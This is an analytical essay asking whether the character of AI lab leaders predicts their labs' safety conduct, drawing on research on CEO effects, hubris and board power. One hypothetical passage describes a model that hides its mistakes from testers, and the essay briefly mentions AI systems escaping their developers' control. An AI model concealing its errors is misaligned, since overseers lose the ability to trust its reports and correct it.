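# Can the character of an AI lab's leadership predict its future safety conduct?

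## What does it mean to predict a lab's conduct from its leaders' character?

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the world's most capable AI models. A handful of these companies decide how to build, test and release systems that could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and that their developers might fail to control. Outsiders see little of that work, so many judge a lab by whether its chief executive seems honest, cautious or hungry for power. Such a judgment is usually also a forecast, which may turn out right or wrong. Someone who calls a lab's leader trustworthy expects the lab to act more safely in future than it would under a worse person.

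### Who leads the labs

Sam Altman is chief executive and Greg Brockman is president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. All three held these posts on 30 November 2026, when they published essays about AI limits. Lotz (2026) reported on the essays that day in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

Google DeepMind's leadership is less simple. Co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 to become chairman of the unit and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president and reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

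At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and Alexandr Wang is chief AI officer. Their joint project is Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division that *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) traces to a single phone call between them. Wang still held his post in late November, according to *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

Elon Musk leads the company formerly called xAI. It merged with his rocket company SpaceX early in 2026 and was renamed SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October, Musk announced another name, SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its share offering, lists Musk as chief executive of the merged company.

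A forecaster may not always know whose character to study. OpenAI and Anthropic are purely AI companies, so their chief executives are the natural choice. For Google DeepMind, the forecaster has to choose among the famous founder, the man who now runs the lab and the man he reports to.

### Why character became an issue

Amodei (2026) gives one of the clearest reasons to care who runs a lab. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he argued that AI's dangers "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", and also on how societies govern it. He was arguing against the view that AI development carries some fixed chance of disaster. On his account, whether a criminal can misuse a model depends on the safeguards its developers install and how they test them. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developers train it, how well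 they can inspect its inner workings, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

Amodei has a stake in this view because he also uses it to justify Anthropic's existence, arguing that if choices matter, a careful company at the front can lower the risk for everyone. The claim is still plausible, but it is a claim about choices, which is quite different from a claim about character. The words "or required" already cover a developer that holds a model back because the law requires it, whatever its leaders are like.

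Laws of that kind are still limited. Earlier in 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* listed the state laws Anthropic had supported in California, New York and Illinois. These are transparency laws, an approach in which developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Amodei thought they were no longer enough and wanted the government to regulate powerful models somewhat like aircraft, with mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and the power to block a release. In September, the White House obtained an Accord on Super Intelligence from the leading companies, but its commitments are voluntary.

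Labs make most of their important decisions in private. Amodei announced that Anthropic has put off training its next model until at least January, but outsiders have no comparable way to learn of a delay that someone proposed and a chief executive refused. Engineers must still choose an employer, investors must choose where to put their money, and regulators and voters must decide how much to leave to a company's good faith. They have little other evidence, so they rely heavily on a leader's reputation.

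The argument over personality goes back at least to November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then took him back within days. In IMD's *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn't be made by "dark personalities"* (2023), the management professor Michael Watkins proposed screening AI leaders psychologically, much as the US military screens people with access to nuclear weapons. He worried about overconfident risk-taking, narcissism, manipulativeness and abusiveness. Watkins granted that these traits sometimes help an ordinary technology company, where a bad bet leads to a failed firm and some lost investments. He thought the potential harm from a bad bet in AI was far too great to accept. The column contains no new data, and its evidence about Altman is mostly a magazine quotation about his stockpile of guns, gold and gas masks.

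### Character, stated values and conduct

People who argue about AI leaders often run together three things that can come apart.

*Character* means a person's lasting tendencies in honesty, caution, ambition and concern for others, as shown across many situations. A single lie or brave refusal does not establish it. *Stated values* are what a leader or company claims to care about in speeches, essays, charters and policies. *Safety conduct* is what a lab does about risk: how it tests its models, whether it delays or withholds them, what it spends on safety work, which problems it discloses, and whether it keeps its commitments. Outsiders can sometimes look up a lab's past conduct.

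In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit". This is a statement of values, and we would have to look at the company's conduct to know whether it acted on them. Conduct is an imperfect guide to character too. A lab might delay a model because its leader is cautious, because it has run short of chips, or because a large customer complained. And a cautious leader might release a model too early out of fear of a rival.

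This mix-up tends to reinforce itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) observed that nobody can read the September essay neutrally. Readers who already think Amodei is a good man see responsible leadership in it, while those who think he is a huckster see more salesmanship. Either group may then count the essay as further evidence about his character, even though their reading of it came from the opinion they already held.

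A *safety framework* is a lab's published set of rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. A rule might require the lab to have certain protections in place before releasing a model that tests show could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Publishing such a rule is a statement of the lab's values, and whether the lab then follows it is a matter of conduct. This is useful to a forecaster because the lab wrote the rule down beforehand, so outsiders can later compare what it did with what it promised, at least where they can see both.

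### Two different predictions

The claim "This lab has good leaders, so it will behave well" can mean that the lab will behave better than its rivals, or that it will keep a given commitment when doing so hurts its interests.

Karpf's essay illustrates how someone can think fairly well of a leader's character and still expect little from the lab's promises. He believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, and rates him above Altman and Musk in this respect. But he also expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. These views are compatible because a lab can behave better than its competitors and still break its word.

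The November essay contains a promise of this expensive kind. Amodei wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". To forecast whether Anthropic would stop, one would need to know what he and his colleagues would do with enormous sums at stake and a strong temptation to keep believing that safety was within reach. Knowing that Amodei is more sincere than some other chief executive does not help much with that forecast.

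Different people need different predictions. An engineer with offers from two labs may only need to know which one is likely to act more safely. A regulator deciding whether to accept a voluntary pledge in place of a law needs to know if the company will keep it.

### The chain from character to conduct

For a leader's character to shape what a lab does, and for outsiders to forecast from it, four things have to hold:

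1. Outsiders can read the trait.
2. The trait shapes the leader's decisions.
3. The leader has the power to decide.
4. The organisation carries the decision out.

A leader's character is harder to judge than it looks. In Watkins's nuclear comparison, trained psychologists examine the person, but the public has to judge a lab's leaders from interviews, essays and other people's stories. Even close observation may not settle the question. In spring 2026, jurors spent weeks on the lawsuit between Musk and Altman. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) described the case as "a battle over character and credibility", and the judge told the court that the outcome would depend on whom the jurors believed.

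Suppose outsiders do read the trait correctly. It still has to affect decisions, against whatever else is pulling on them. Karpf accepts that Amodei's worry about AI is real and argues that it comes second to commercial ambition, since Amodei is not worried enough to put off selling Anthropic's shares to the public. This is suggestive, but it is one act, and it fits more than one story. Amodei's own theory is that a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practices with more force than a trailing one, and a worried man who believed that might well want to raise the money too. (He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.)

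How much power a leader has to make decisions varies from lab to lab. According to Witman, Wang needed only a 44-minute call and a memo to win Zuckerberg's trust and, with it, a bet of more than $100 billion. Where one person can make a bet that large for a company, his character plausibly matters a great deal. Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai, so his caution or lack of it will matter less whenever Pichai disagrees.

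Other people have to carry out a leader's decisions. Most of the factors that Amodei lists as determining the risk, such as careful training and well-tested safeguards, are part of engineers' daily work. A chief executive can order a thorough test and never learn that a team under deadline cut it short.

Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for. If careful leaders attract careful staff, a leader's character could predict the lab's conduct even on matters the leader isn't involved in. The leader's character would then be a sign of what kind of company the lab is, and only a small part of the cause of its conduct. A forecaster can use that sign, though it may stop being reliable when the staff change or lose their influence.

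### What the numbers mean

Studies of leaders tend to report their findings in a few statistical terms, which an invented example can explain. Suppose 50 of 100 companies have overconfident chief executives. Over ten years, 20 companies have a serious safety failure, 14 of them under the overconfident leaders and 6 under the others.

The *base rate* is how often something happens in the relevant group, ignoring what is known about any particular case. Here it is 20 in 100, or 20%.

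The *odds ratio* compares the odds of failure in the two groups. Under overconfident leaders 14 companies fail and 36 do not, which gives odds of 14 to 36, or about 0.39. Under the others the odds are 6 to 44, or about 0.14. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an odds ratio of roughly 2.9. That is not the same as being 2.9 times as likely to fail. The risks are 28% and 12%, so the overconfident group is about 2.3 times as likely. (Where researchers measure a trait on a scale, the odds ratio is the factor by which the odds change with each step up.)

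A *correlation* measures how closely two things go together. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means a perfect match. In this example it is 0.2, which seems weak next to an odds ratio of 2.9, although both describe the same 100 companies.

How useful the trait is depends on what one wants to predict. If we draw one company at random from each group, then in about two thirds of pairs both companies fail or neither does, and the trait does not distinguish them. When only one fails, it is the overconfident leader's company about three times in four, so the trait is a decent guide to which of two companies is worse. It is a poor predictor of whether a single company will fail. Anyone who predicted failure for every overconfident leader would be wrong in 36 cases out of 50, and would miss the 6 failures in the other group.

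All this assumes that outsiders know which leaders are overconfident. If they classify only seven in ten correctly, the failure rates in the resulting two groups become about 23% and 17%, and the odds ratio drops from 2.9 to 1.5. Errors in judging character would therefore hide much of a real effect even if the other links held. Nobody can calculate figures like these for the frontier labs, which are too few and too young, so a forecaster has to take them from studies of chief executives in other industries.

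## How much do chief executives shape what companies do?

*Upper Echelons* (Hambrick and Mason, 1984) argued that the backgrounds of top managers partly predict what an organisation does and how well it performs. This *upper echelons theory* is the main academic case for paying attention to who runs a lab. Until the 1980s, many theorists of organisations thought that managers made little difference, because companies were slow to change and markets and institutions left managers few real choices.

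### How a leader's values enter a company's choices

The theory starts from the fact that managers of a large company face far more information than they can take in. *Upper Echelons Theory* (Bekos and Chari, 2026) describes three filters that shape how a leader sees a situation. Leaders look at only part of the situation, notice only some of what they look at, and interpret what they notice through their experience and values. They act on the resulting picture, and their values also affect which outcomes they prefer.

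Suppose a lab's testers find that a new model sometimes hides its mistakes. One chief executive has never asked to see such results. Another skims the report for anything that might change the launch date. A third reads it closely and decides that it describes a minor bug. A fourth sees a reason to delay. The first three release the model, though none of them knowingly chose danger over safety. If the theory is right, a leader's values can affect safety conduct even when nobody remembers making a decision about safety.

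Hambrick and Mason also expected a company's choices to be easier to predict from its whole top team than from its chief executive alone, because chief executives share power with their colleagues. Bekos and Chari cite later research that supports this. By this reasoning, studying Dario Amodei or Sam Altman alone should predict their labs' choices less well than studying their whole leadership teams.

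Donald Hambrick later added an important condition. With Sydney Finkelstein, he argued in 1987 that leaders' traits show up in a company's conduct only as far as the leaders have *managerial discretion*, meaning freedom of action. Wangrow, Schepker and Barker (2015), in *Managerial Discretion*, review the research on this idea and describe three sources of discretion:

- **The industry.** Leaders have more freedom where products differ and the market is growing, and less where regulation is heavy or suppliers and customers are powerful.
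- **The organisation.** Spare cash and talent widen the options, while size, age, fixed routines and powerful insiders narrow them.
- **The leader.** Some people see options that others miss, or tolerate uncertainty better.

Bekos and Chari report evidence that executives matter more where they have more freedom to act. Chief executives' characteristics were more strongly linked to company performance in the United States than in Japan, and top management teams influenced changes of strategy more in the computer industry than in natural gas. But Wangrow and colleagues found that few studies had tested the idea itself, and that most had measured only how much freedom an industry gives executives.

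### How researchers measure a CEO effect

To find out how much leaders matter, researchers collect an outcome, such as profitability, for many companies over many years. They treat each company's result in a given year as an overall average plus five parts, which come from the year, the industry, the company, the chief executive and everything else. *Variance* is the average squared distance of the results from their mean. If the five parts are unrelated, their variances add up:

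V(total) = V(year) + V(industry) + V(company) + V(CEO) + V(residual)

The *CEO effect* is V(CEO) divided by V(total). A CEO effect of 30% means that 30% of the variation in an outcome is associated with who is chief executive, not that the chief executive makes 30% of the decisions. If every company had an equally cautious leader with absolute power, the CEO effect on caution would be zero, because caution wouldn't vary with who was in charge.

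The effects of chief executives and companies are hard to separate. A company that had good leaders for twenty years looks like a good company, so researchers have to decide how much of its results to attribute to each. The usual method enters the chief executives last, so it attributes to them only the variation that the year, industry and company don't explain. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, found a CEO effect of 18.0% with the usual order and 52.8% when they entered the chief executives first.

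*Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) separated managers' influence from that of their companies by tracking about 500 top managers who changed jobs among about 600 large American companies. If a manager's old company made unusually many acquisitions and the new one did too after the manager arrived, that counted as evidence of a personal style. Statistical models that already allowed for lasting differences between companies explained, on average, more than four percentage points more of the variation in company behavior when managers were added.

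For some decisions the rise was much larger. When Bertrand and Schoar added chief executives to their model, the share of variation it explained in the number of acquisitions rose from 25% to 28%. Adding finance chiefs and other top executives raised it to 36%. Among those other executives, chief operating officers and heads of divisions accounted for most of the rise. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are both divisions of larger companies, so the people who run them could matter in addition to the chief executives above them.

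Bertrand and Schoar did not present their figures as causal estimates, because companies don't hire managers at random. A board that has already decided to expand may look for someone with a record of buying other companies. The new manager would then be carrying out the board's decision.

### How large the effect appears to be

Quigley and Hambrick (2015), in *Has the "CEO Effect" Increased in Recent Decades?*, looked at 1,015 American companies and 2,732 chief executives between 1950 and 2009. They split the variance in return on sales, which is profit divided by revenue, as follows:

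| Part | 1950–1969 | 1970–1989 | 1990–2009 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Year | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Industry | 38.7% | 10.2% | 3.7% |
| Company | 41.8% | 34.6% | 33.7% |
| CEO | 4.1% | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| Unexplained | 12.3% | 42.6% | 44.7% |

The CEO effect roughly quadrupled, while a company's industry came to matter far less. In the most recent period, the company itself still accounted for about twice as much as its chief executive.

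Profit is a poor stand-in for safety conduct, since a leader can make careful decisions and still lose money in a recession. A closer comparison is corporate social responsibility, which is what companies do for workers, communities, the environment and others beyond what the law requires. In *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?*, Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022) chose to study it because companies decide on it deliberately. They used two sets of ratings of American companies. The larger set covered 1,199 chief executives at 819 companies and gave a CEO effect of 29.8%, and the smaller gave 30.3%.

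These figures depend partly on a method that Hambrick and Quigley introduced in *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance* (2014). Wernicke and colleagues explain it with an imaginary company whose three successive leaders score 5, 10 and 12. Older methods measure the second leader's contribution as 1, the difference from the company's average of 9. The newer method measures it as 5, the difference from the first leader's score. The newer method seems fairer to a leader who inherited a bad situation, but it also attributes to chief executives some variation that older methods attribute to companies.

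When Wernicke and colleagues tried other methods on the larger set of ratings, they got smaller effects:

| Method | CEO effect |
|---|---:|
| Compare each leader with the predecessor | 29.8% |
| Multilevel model | 22.3% |
| Follow leaders who changed companies, and include their colleagues who stayed | 15.3% |
| Enter year, industry, company and CEO in order | 12.7% |
| Follow only leaders who changed companies | 6.8% |

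The lowest figure comes from only 48 chief executives who moved between companies, and people who have led two large companies may be unusual. I don't put much weight on that figure, or on 30% as a best estimate.

Wernicke and colleagues also separated the good things companies did from "concerns", which record potential problems. Safety failures at an AI lab seem more like concerns. The CEO effect on concerns was 21.2%, the lowest of all the categories. The industry effect was 13.5% for concerns, compared with 4.1% for the overall rating. So leaders may matter somewhat less for avoiding harm than for doing extra good.

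### Can chance pass for a CEO effect?

*The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects* (Fitza, 2014) objected that these methods can attribute the effects of chance to chief executives. If every company's yearly results were pure noise, independent from one year to the next, with variance σ², then the sum over a five-year tenure would have variance 5σ², and the average would have variance 5σ²/25 = σ²/5. Average results would therefore still differ between chief executives, and a model with a separate term for each leader would count that fifth of the yearly variance as the effect of leadership, even though leaders had no effect.

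Fitza tested this by replacing companies' real profits with random numbers. The real data gave a CEO effect of 17.7%, and the random numbers gave 13.3%. Fitza concluded that only 3.9 to 5.0% of the variance in performance could clearly be distinguished from chance.

Quigley and Graffin repeated the exercise without leaders who had served only one year, since a separate term in the model for such a leader fits that year perfectly. They got 18.0% from real data and 11.0% from random numbers. We can predict the 11.0% by counting the terms in the model. Their data had 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 companies over 20,348 company-years. The company averages account for 1,399 of the leader terms, which leaves 2,228, and 2,228 divided by 20,348 is 10.9%.

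This also explains why subtracting the random result from the real one removes too much. The simulated data are all noise, so the leader terms absorb about 11% of the total variance. In the real data, noise made up only about 54% of the variance after the standard correction for the number of terms, so the same terms would absorb about 11% of that 54%, or 6 percentage points. Subtracting 6 points from the real result of 18% leaves about 12% for the chief executives.

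Quigley and Graffin's corrected figures were 13.0% for the real data and 0.0% for the random numbers. They also used a multilevel model, which estimates how much leaders' averages vary beyond what yearly noise would produce, and got 21.8% and 0.1%. This answers the objection well as long as luck in one year is unrelated to luck in the next.

Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck, whichever method one uses. Luck that lasts for years could be mistaken for a CEO's influence. A lucky product can bring in money for years, and so can a rival's collapse. Suppose that the correlation between the luck of one year and the next is 0.5, between years two apart 0.25, and so on. The five-year averages then account for about 45% of the variance, instead of the 20% expected if years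 were independent. If we ignore differences between companies, a correction designed for independent years would still attribute about 31% of the variance to the leaders.

Real luck may persist less than this, and a company's own average would absorb some of it. Still, the problem affects the other findings too. In Quigley and Hambrick's table, the unexplained share grew almost as fast as the CEO effect, so more noise could explain much of the increase. The CEO effect also rose in their multilevel model, from 8.6% to 26.4%. Independent yearly noise would not easily produce that rise, but lasting luck might.

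Ratings of social responsibility depend less on luck than profits do, but they may drift slowly for reasons unrelated to the leader. New customers may demand cleaner suppliers, or a generation of employees may retire. If the drift falls within one leader's tenure, the model's estimate of that leader's effect includes it. So I think the true CEO effect on this kind of conduct is probably below 30%, though I can't tell from the studies how far below.

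### When leaders fall ill or die

Illness and death remove leaders at times that no board chose, so they help show whether the leader caused a change in the company. Wernicke and colleagues separately analysed 359 changes of chief executive that followed a death, a health problem or a natural retirement. The CEO effect in this group was 26.9%, close to the figure for the whole sample. This makes it less likely that the effect came from boards replacing the leader and changing policy at the same time. But the boards still chose the successors, and may have picked people to suit a new direction.

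Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon avoided this difficulty in *Do CEOs Matter?* (2020) by using Danish records to study companies whose chief executives went into hospital. Profitability and investment fell while the chief executive was away. Because the companies had the same leader before and after, a better match with a new leader could not explain the change. The effects were larger in growing companies, family-controlled companies and industries that rely heavily on skilled people. The hospitalisation of other senior executives did not have similar effects.

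This evidence seems relevant to AI labs, which are growing quickly and rely on skilled people. But it concerns the loss of a leader's time and attention. A company may do worse without its chief executive because nobody else can sign a contract or settle a dispute, and we can learn little from that about what would happen if someone more cautious took the job.

In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared countries' economic growth before and after a national leader died in office from natural causes or an accident, using cases since the Second World War. Growth rose or fell by more than chance would predict. The effect was strong under autocrats, especially those with few constraints on their power, but the researchers found little sign of it in democracies.

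This pattern is what we would expect from Hambrick's condition, and it comes from deaths whose timing was unrelated to the economy. Evidence about countries and economic growth may not carry over to companies and safety conduct, but it gives us a reason to ask how closely each lab's leader resembles an unconstrained ruler.

### Who can overrule the leaders of the labs?

Zuckerberg and Musk have the most formal power. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta with a much smaller part of its stock, because he owns many of the shares that carry ten votes each. Musk has voting control of SpaceX, which now includes his AI lab. Other shareholders in either company can complain or sell, but they can't outvote the chief executive.

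Google DeepMind has no comparable independence because it is part of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu has run its daily operations since Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026. Kavukcuoglu answers to Sundar Pichai, who answers to Alphabet's board. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have special shares that give them about half of Alphabet's votes.

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, formally controls OpenAI. Under the restructuring completed in October 2025, the Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, although it received only about a quarter of the shares. Its safety committee can also halt a model's release. On paper, Altman is much easier to overrule than Zuckerberg. But most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board under the new structure, which weakens the separation between the two boards. And when an earlier board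 dismissed Altman in 2023, he returned within days, so a legal right to remove a leader may be hard to use.

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Under the plan Anthropic described in 2023, the trustees would gain the right to elect a majority of the board, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. This exception matters more once a company moves towards selling shares to the public, because a listing can change who the stockholders are and what they want. To judge how freely Amodei can act, a forecaster needs the terms in the listing documents as well as the 2023 description.

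Where boards have real power, their members deserve as much study as the chief executive. *Strategic Leaders and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Wang, Devine and colleagues, 2024) combined 318 samples and found that board characteristics were more strongly related to social responsibility than executive characteristics were. People who discuss OpenAI and Anthropic usually say much more about Altman and Amodei than about the directors who could replace them.

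Schoar, Yeung and Zuo, in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, found that managers had more effect on one kind of financial risk in smaller companies and in those without an independent board. Wernicke and colleagues found a modest difference for social responsibility, estimating a CEO effect of 32.7% in industries that allow leaders a lot of discretion and 27.0% in those that allow little. They left out heavily regulated industries such as finance, so their comparison may miss the tightest constraints. Even so, it gives no reason for a forecast to ignore a leader who has a strong board.

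Voting control is only one source of a chief executive's discretion. AI companies work in a fast-growing industry with few binding safety laws, which gives all their leaders a good deal of freedom. But the companies need huge amounts of money and computing power, often from a few suppliers, and their best researchers can leave for a rival. Voting control protects Musk and Zuckerberg from dismissal but does not remove these pressures.

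### Who leads and what they are like

The chief executive term in these models captures whatever was distinctive about that person's time in charge, including honesty and caution but also technical skill, contacts, instructions from the board and lasting luck. An effect of who leads may therefore not reflect character. Quigley and Hambrick acknowledge that their method does not show which qualities make a leader's contribution good or bad.

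Researchers who study particular qualities of chief executives and other managers often choose ones that are easy to observe. Bertrand and Schoar found that managers with a business degree tended to follow more aggressive strategies, and that older generations of chief executives were more conservative. Wang, Holmes and colleagues combined 308 studies in *Do CEOs Matter to Firm Strategic Actions and Firm Performance?* (2016) and found that companies' strategies were associated with their chief executives' tenure, education, career experience and positive view of themselves. Only the last of these is close to what people mean by character.

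Suppose, for illustration, that chief executives account for 30% of the variance in labs' safety conduct. Someone who knew each leader's exact contribution, and nothing else, could make forecasts that correlate at about 0.55 (the square root of 0.30) with what the labs did. If character accounts for a quarter of that 30%, perfect knowledge of character would explain 7.5% of the variance, and the correlation would fall to about 0.27. Nobody has measured the true fraction for AI labs. Researchers also estimate a leader's contribution after seeing the results, whereas a forecaster has to judge the person beforehand.

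It is also not obvious which traits a forecaster should worry about. Wernicke and colleagues cite studies that linked narcissism in chief executives to higher social responsibility ratings and hubris to lower ones, although most people would count both as faults.

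## Does hubris in a chief executive predict recklessness?

*Hubris* is exaggerated confidence in one's own judgment, often fed by power, success and praise. When Michael Watkins proposed screening AI leaders, he assumed that people with hubris, or the related faults of overconfidence and narcissism, take reckless risks. Researchers have tested that assumption on thousands of ordinary companies, and their findings vary considerably with the kind of risk.

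### Hubris, narcissism and overconfidence

*Overconfidence* means expecting better results from one's own decisions than the evidence supports. *Narcissism* is a personality trait that combines a grand view of oneself with a constant need for admiration. *Narcissism at the CEO–TMT Interface* (Junge et al., 2024) cites a definition that includes "a grandiose yet fragile sense of self". *Hubris* adds pride to overconfidence, according to *The Origin of Failure* (2017), and in some accounts it also includes a belief that ordinary rules don't apply to oneself.

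Suppose a lab's tests suggest that a new model could help an amateur make a virus. An overconfident chief executive underestimates the chance that the safeguards will fail, but she may change her mind if a colleague shows her the error. A hubristic chief executive doesn't consult the colleague. A narcissistic one might see the danger clearly and launch the model anyway to win admiration, or hold it back if restraint would win more. These differences may explain why narcissism and hubris had opposite associations with social responsibility.

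### Judging leaders from public traces

Chief executives of large companies rarely agree to take personality tests, and those who did would have good reason to shade their answers. Researchers therefore use *unobtrusive measures*, which are estimates of personality from public traces. Each trace can have other causes:

| Public trace | Trait inferred | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable press coverage | Hubris | Good results, a famous product, a skilled press office |
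| Pay far above the next executive's | Hubris or narcissism | A generous board, an inexperienced deputy |
| A large photograph of the leader alone in the annual report | Narcissism | House style, a designer's choice |
| Frequent use of "I" and "me" in interviews | Narcissism | Personal questions, a habit of taking responsibility |
| Rating the company's results above what its accounts show | Hubris | Progress that the accounts don't yet reflect |
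| Keeping share options that a cautious person would cash in | Overconfidence | Inside knowledge, taxes, pressure from the board, a taste for risk |

The same pay gap counts as hubris in some studies and narcissism in others, so the labels are less distinct than the definitions.

The options used to measure hubris give an executive the right to buy shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day the company granted the options. If that price was $10 and the shares now trade at $20, the executive can buy a share, sell it and keep $10. Chief executives already depend on one company for their salary, savings and reputation, so a cautious one will take a large gain when they can and invest the money elsewhere.

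In *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, Malmendier and Tate (2007) called a chief executive a "Longholder" if they had at least once kept a stock option into its final year when the share price was already at least 40% above the exercise price. Longholders typically ended up with less money than if they had sold and diversified, which is hard to explain if they were waiting because of good inside information. Journalists also described them as "confident" or "optimistic" more often than expected by chance.

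This is probably the best of the measures, because it records what people did with their own money. It is still rough, since Malmendier and Tate's second version, based on options with five years left to run, correlated with it at only 0.47. Young private companies don't publish such records, so outsiders can seldom apply the test to the head of a new lab.

### Takeovers and bets on technology

In a 1997 study of 106 large takeovers, Mathew Hayward and Donald Hambrick examined why buyers so often pay far more than the market price of the company they are buying. They used three signs of hubris: the buyer's recent success, recent press praise for its chief executive, and the gap between the chief executive's pay and the next executive's. All three were associated with higher premiums over the market price, as was a score that combined them. The association was stronger when the board had many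 company insiders or when the chief executive also chaired it. On average the buyers' shareholders lost money, and they lost more when the signs of hubris were stronger.

Recent success is a weak sign of pride, since a successful company can also afford to pay more. Malmendier and Tate's evidence is better because it doesn't rely on success or praise. They studied 394 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. Longholders made at least one acquisition in 108 of 662 company-years (16.3%), while other chief executives did so in 343 of 3,249 (10.6%), an odds ratio of 1.65. The relation also held when they compared different chief executives of the same company.

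The overconfident leaders, or Longholders, made more deals, and investors thought less of those deals. Over the three days around an announcement, the buyer's shares fell by an average of 0.90% under a Longholder and 0.12% under other chief executives.

A forecaster would do slightly less well than these figures suggest, because the Longholder label applies to a leader's whole career, including the years before he first held an option to the end of its term. When Malmendier and Tate applied the label only to the years after he had done so, the odds ratio fell to 1.48 and the evidence for it was weaker.

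They also distinguished overconfident executives from those who buy companies to build an empire at their shareholders' expense. Empire builders should cash in their own options early because they know the deals are bad, whereas overconfident executives keep their money in the company because they believe in what they are doing. Evidence that a lab's leader sincerely thinks his models are safe is therefore not evidence against overconfidence.

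In *It's all about me* (2007), Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick studied narcissism in 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004. They scored each leader on signs such as photographs, press releases, pronouns and relative pay from the second and third years in the job, then looked at what the company did afterwards. This order makes the study more useful for forecasting than one that measures everything at once. According to the American Management Association's article *The Chief Egotistical Officer* (2019), companies with more narcissistic leaders changed strategy more, made more and bigger acquisitions, and had more extreme and volatile profits, but their average performance was no better or worse.

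Watkins thought a bad bet at an AI lab could do unacceptable harm. If so, a trait in its chief executive that widens the range of outcomes is dangerous even if the average outcome stays the same.

In other studies, "risk" means something closer to ambition. HKUST's *Overconfident CEOs and Firm Risk Taking* (2011) summarises a study by Jiatao Li and Yi Tang, who used a survey of 2,790 Chinese manufacturers in 2000. They scored hubris by comparing each chief executive's rating of the company's recent financial performance with its actual return on assets. The more chief executives overrated their companies, the more likely they were to invest in new or advanced technology. The link was stronger where they had more freedom to act: when they also chaired the board, when the company did a lot of research, and when its market was growing fast or was hard to predict. It was weaker in older and larger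 companies, and under politically appointed chief executives.

Most of the conditions that strengthened the link fit a frontier lab rather well. But investing in new technology isn't reckless in itself, and a lab does it all the time whoever is in charge. Tang, Li and Yang's *What I See, What I Do* presented a similar relation as a benefit, finding more innovation under hubristic executives both in China and in American high-tech companies. Claudia Arena, Giovanna Michelon and Grzegorz Trojanowski reported on the LSE Business Review blog that hubristic British chief executives introduced more environmental innovations. An uncertain environment, the condition easiest to recognise in AI, weakened the effect of hubris in their data but strengthened it in Li and Tang's.

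Miao, Coombs and colleagues combined earlier studies in *CEO overconfidence and firm performance* (2023) and found that companies with overconfident chief executives tended to perform better overall. The relation was stronger in assertive, individualistic cultures that tolerate uncertainty, and companies' willingness to act entrepreneurially explained part of it. Boards may therefore have good commercial reasons to choose overconfident leaders, and investors to back them. That would make overconfidence common among leaders of AI companies and less useful for telling them apart.

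### Hubris and false accounts

*Hubris and Unethical Decision Making* (McManus, 2016) comes closer to studying misconduct. McManus matched each of 71 American companies that had announced serious corrections to their published accounts in the summer of 2002 with a company of similar size in the same industry that had not. He compared their chief executives on press coverage, relative pay, the length of their official biographies, and whether they had founded the company.

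Pay and biographies gave the clearest results. When the ratio of the chief executive's pay to the next executive's rose by one, for example from equal pay to double, the odds of a correction were 1.63 times as high. Each extra word of biography multiplied the odds by 1.0098, so 52 extra words, a typical difference between the leaders in his sample, multiplied them by about 1.7. Founders had odds 1.77 times those of other chief executives, but neither this result nor the one for press coverage met the usual standard of statistical significance.

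McManus selected the sample so that half the companies had corrected their accounts, so these figures can't be used to estimate how likely a hubristic leader is to falsify accounts. Some corrections also follow honest mistakes. He counted press articles up to July 2002, after the false profits had begun at many of the companies, and those profits could have brought their leaders some of the publicity. He acknowledged that his measures could not separate hubris from narcissism.

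McManus's explanation is that accounting rules leave room for judgment, so a leader who is certain that profits will recover may treat a bad quarter as an aberration and report what he thinks the company is really worth. On this theory, he never notices that he is facing an ethical question. McManus gives the example of Franklin Raines, chief executive of the mortgage company Fannie Mae. When a regulator alleged that the company had overstated its earnings, Raines demanded that the Securities and Exchange Commission investigate, and said he should be held accountable if it found against him. It did, and Fannie Mae corrected its earnings by $6.3 billion and Raines lost his job.

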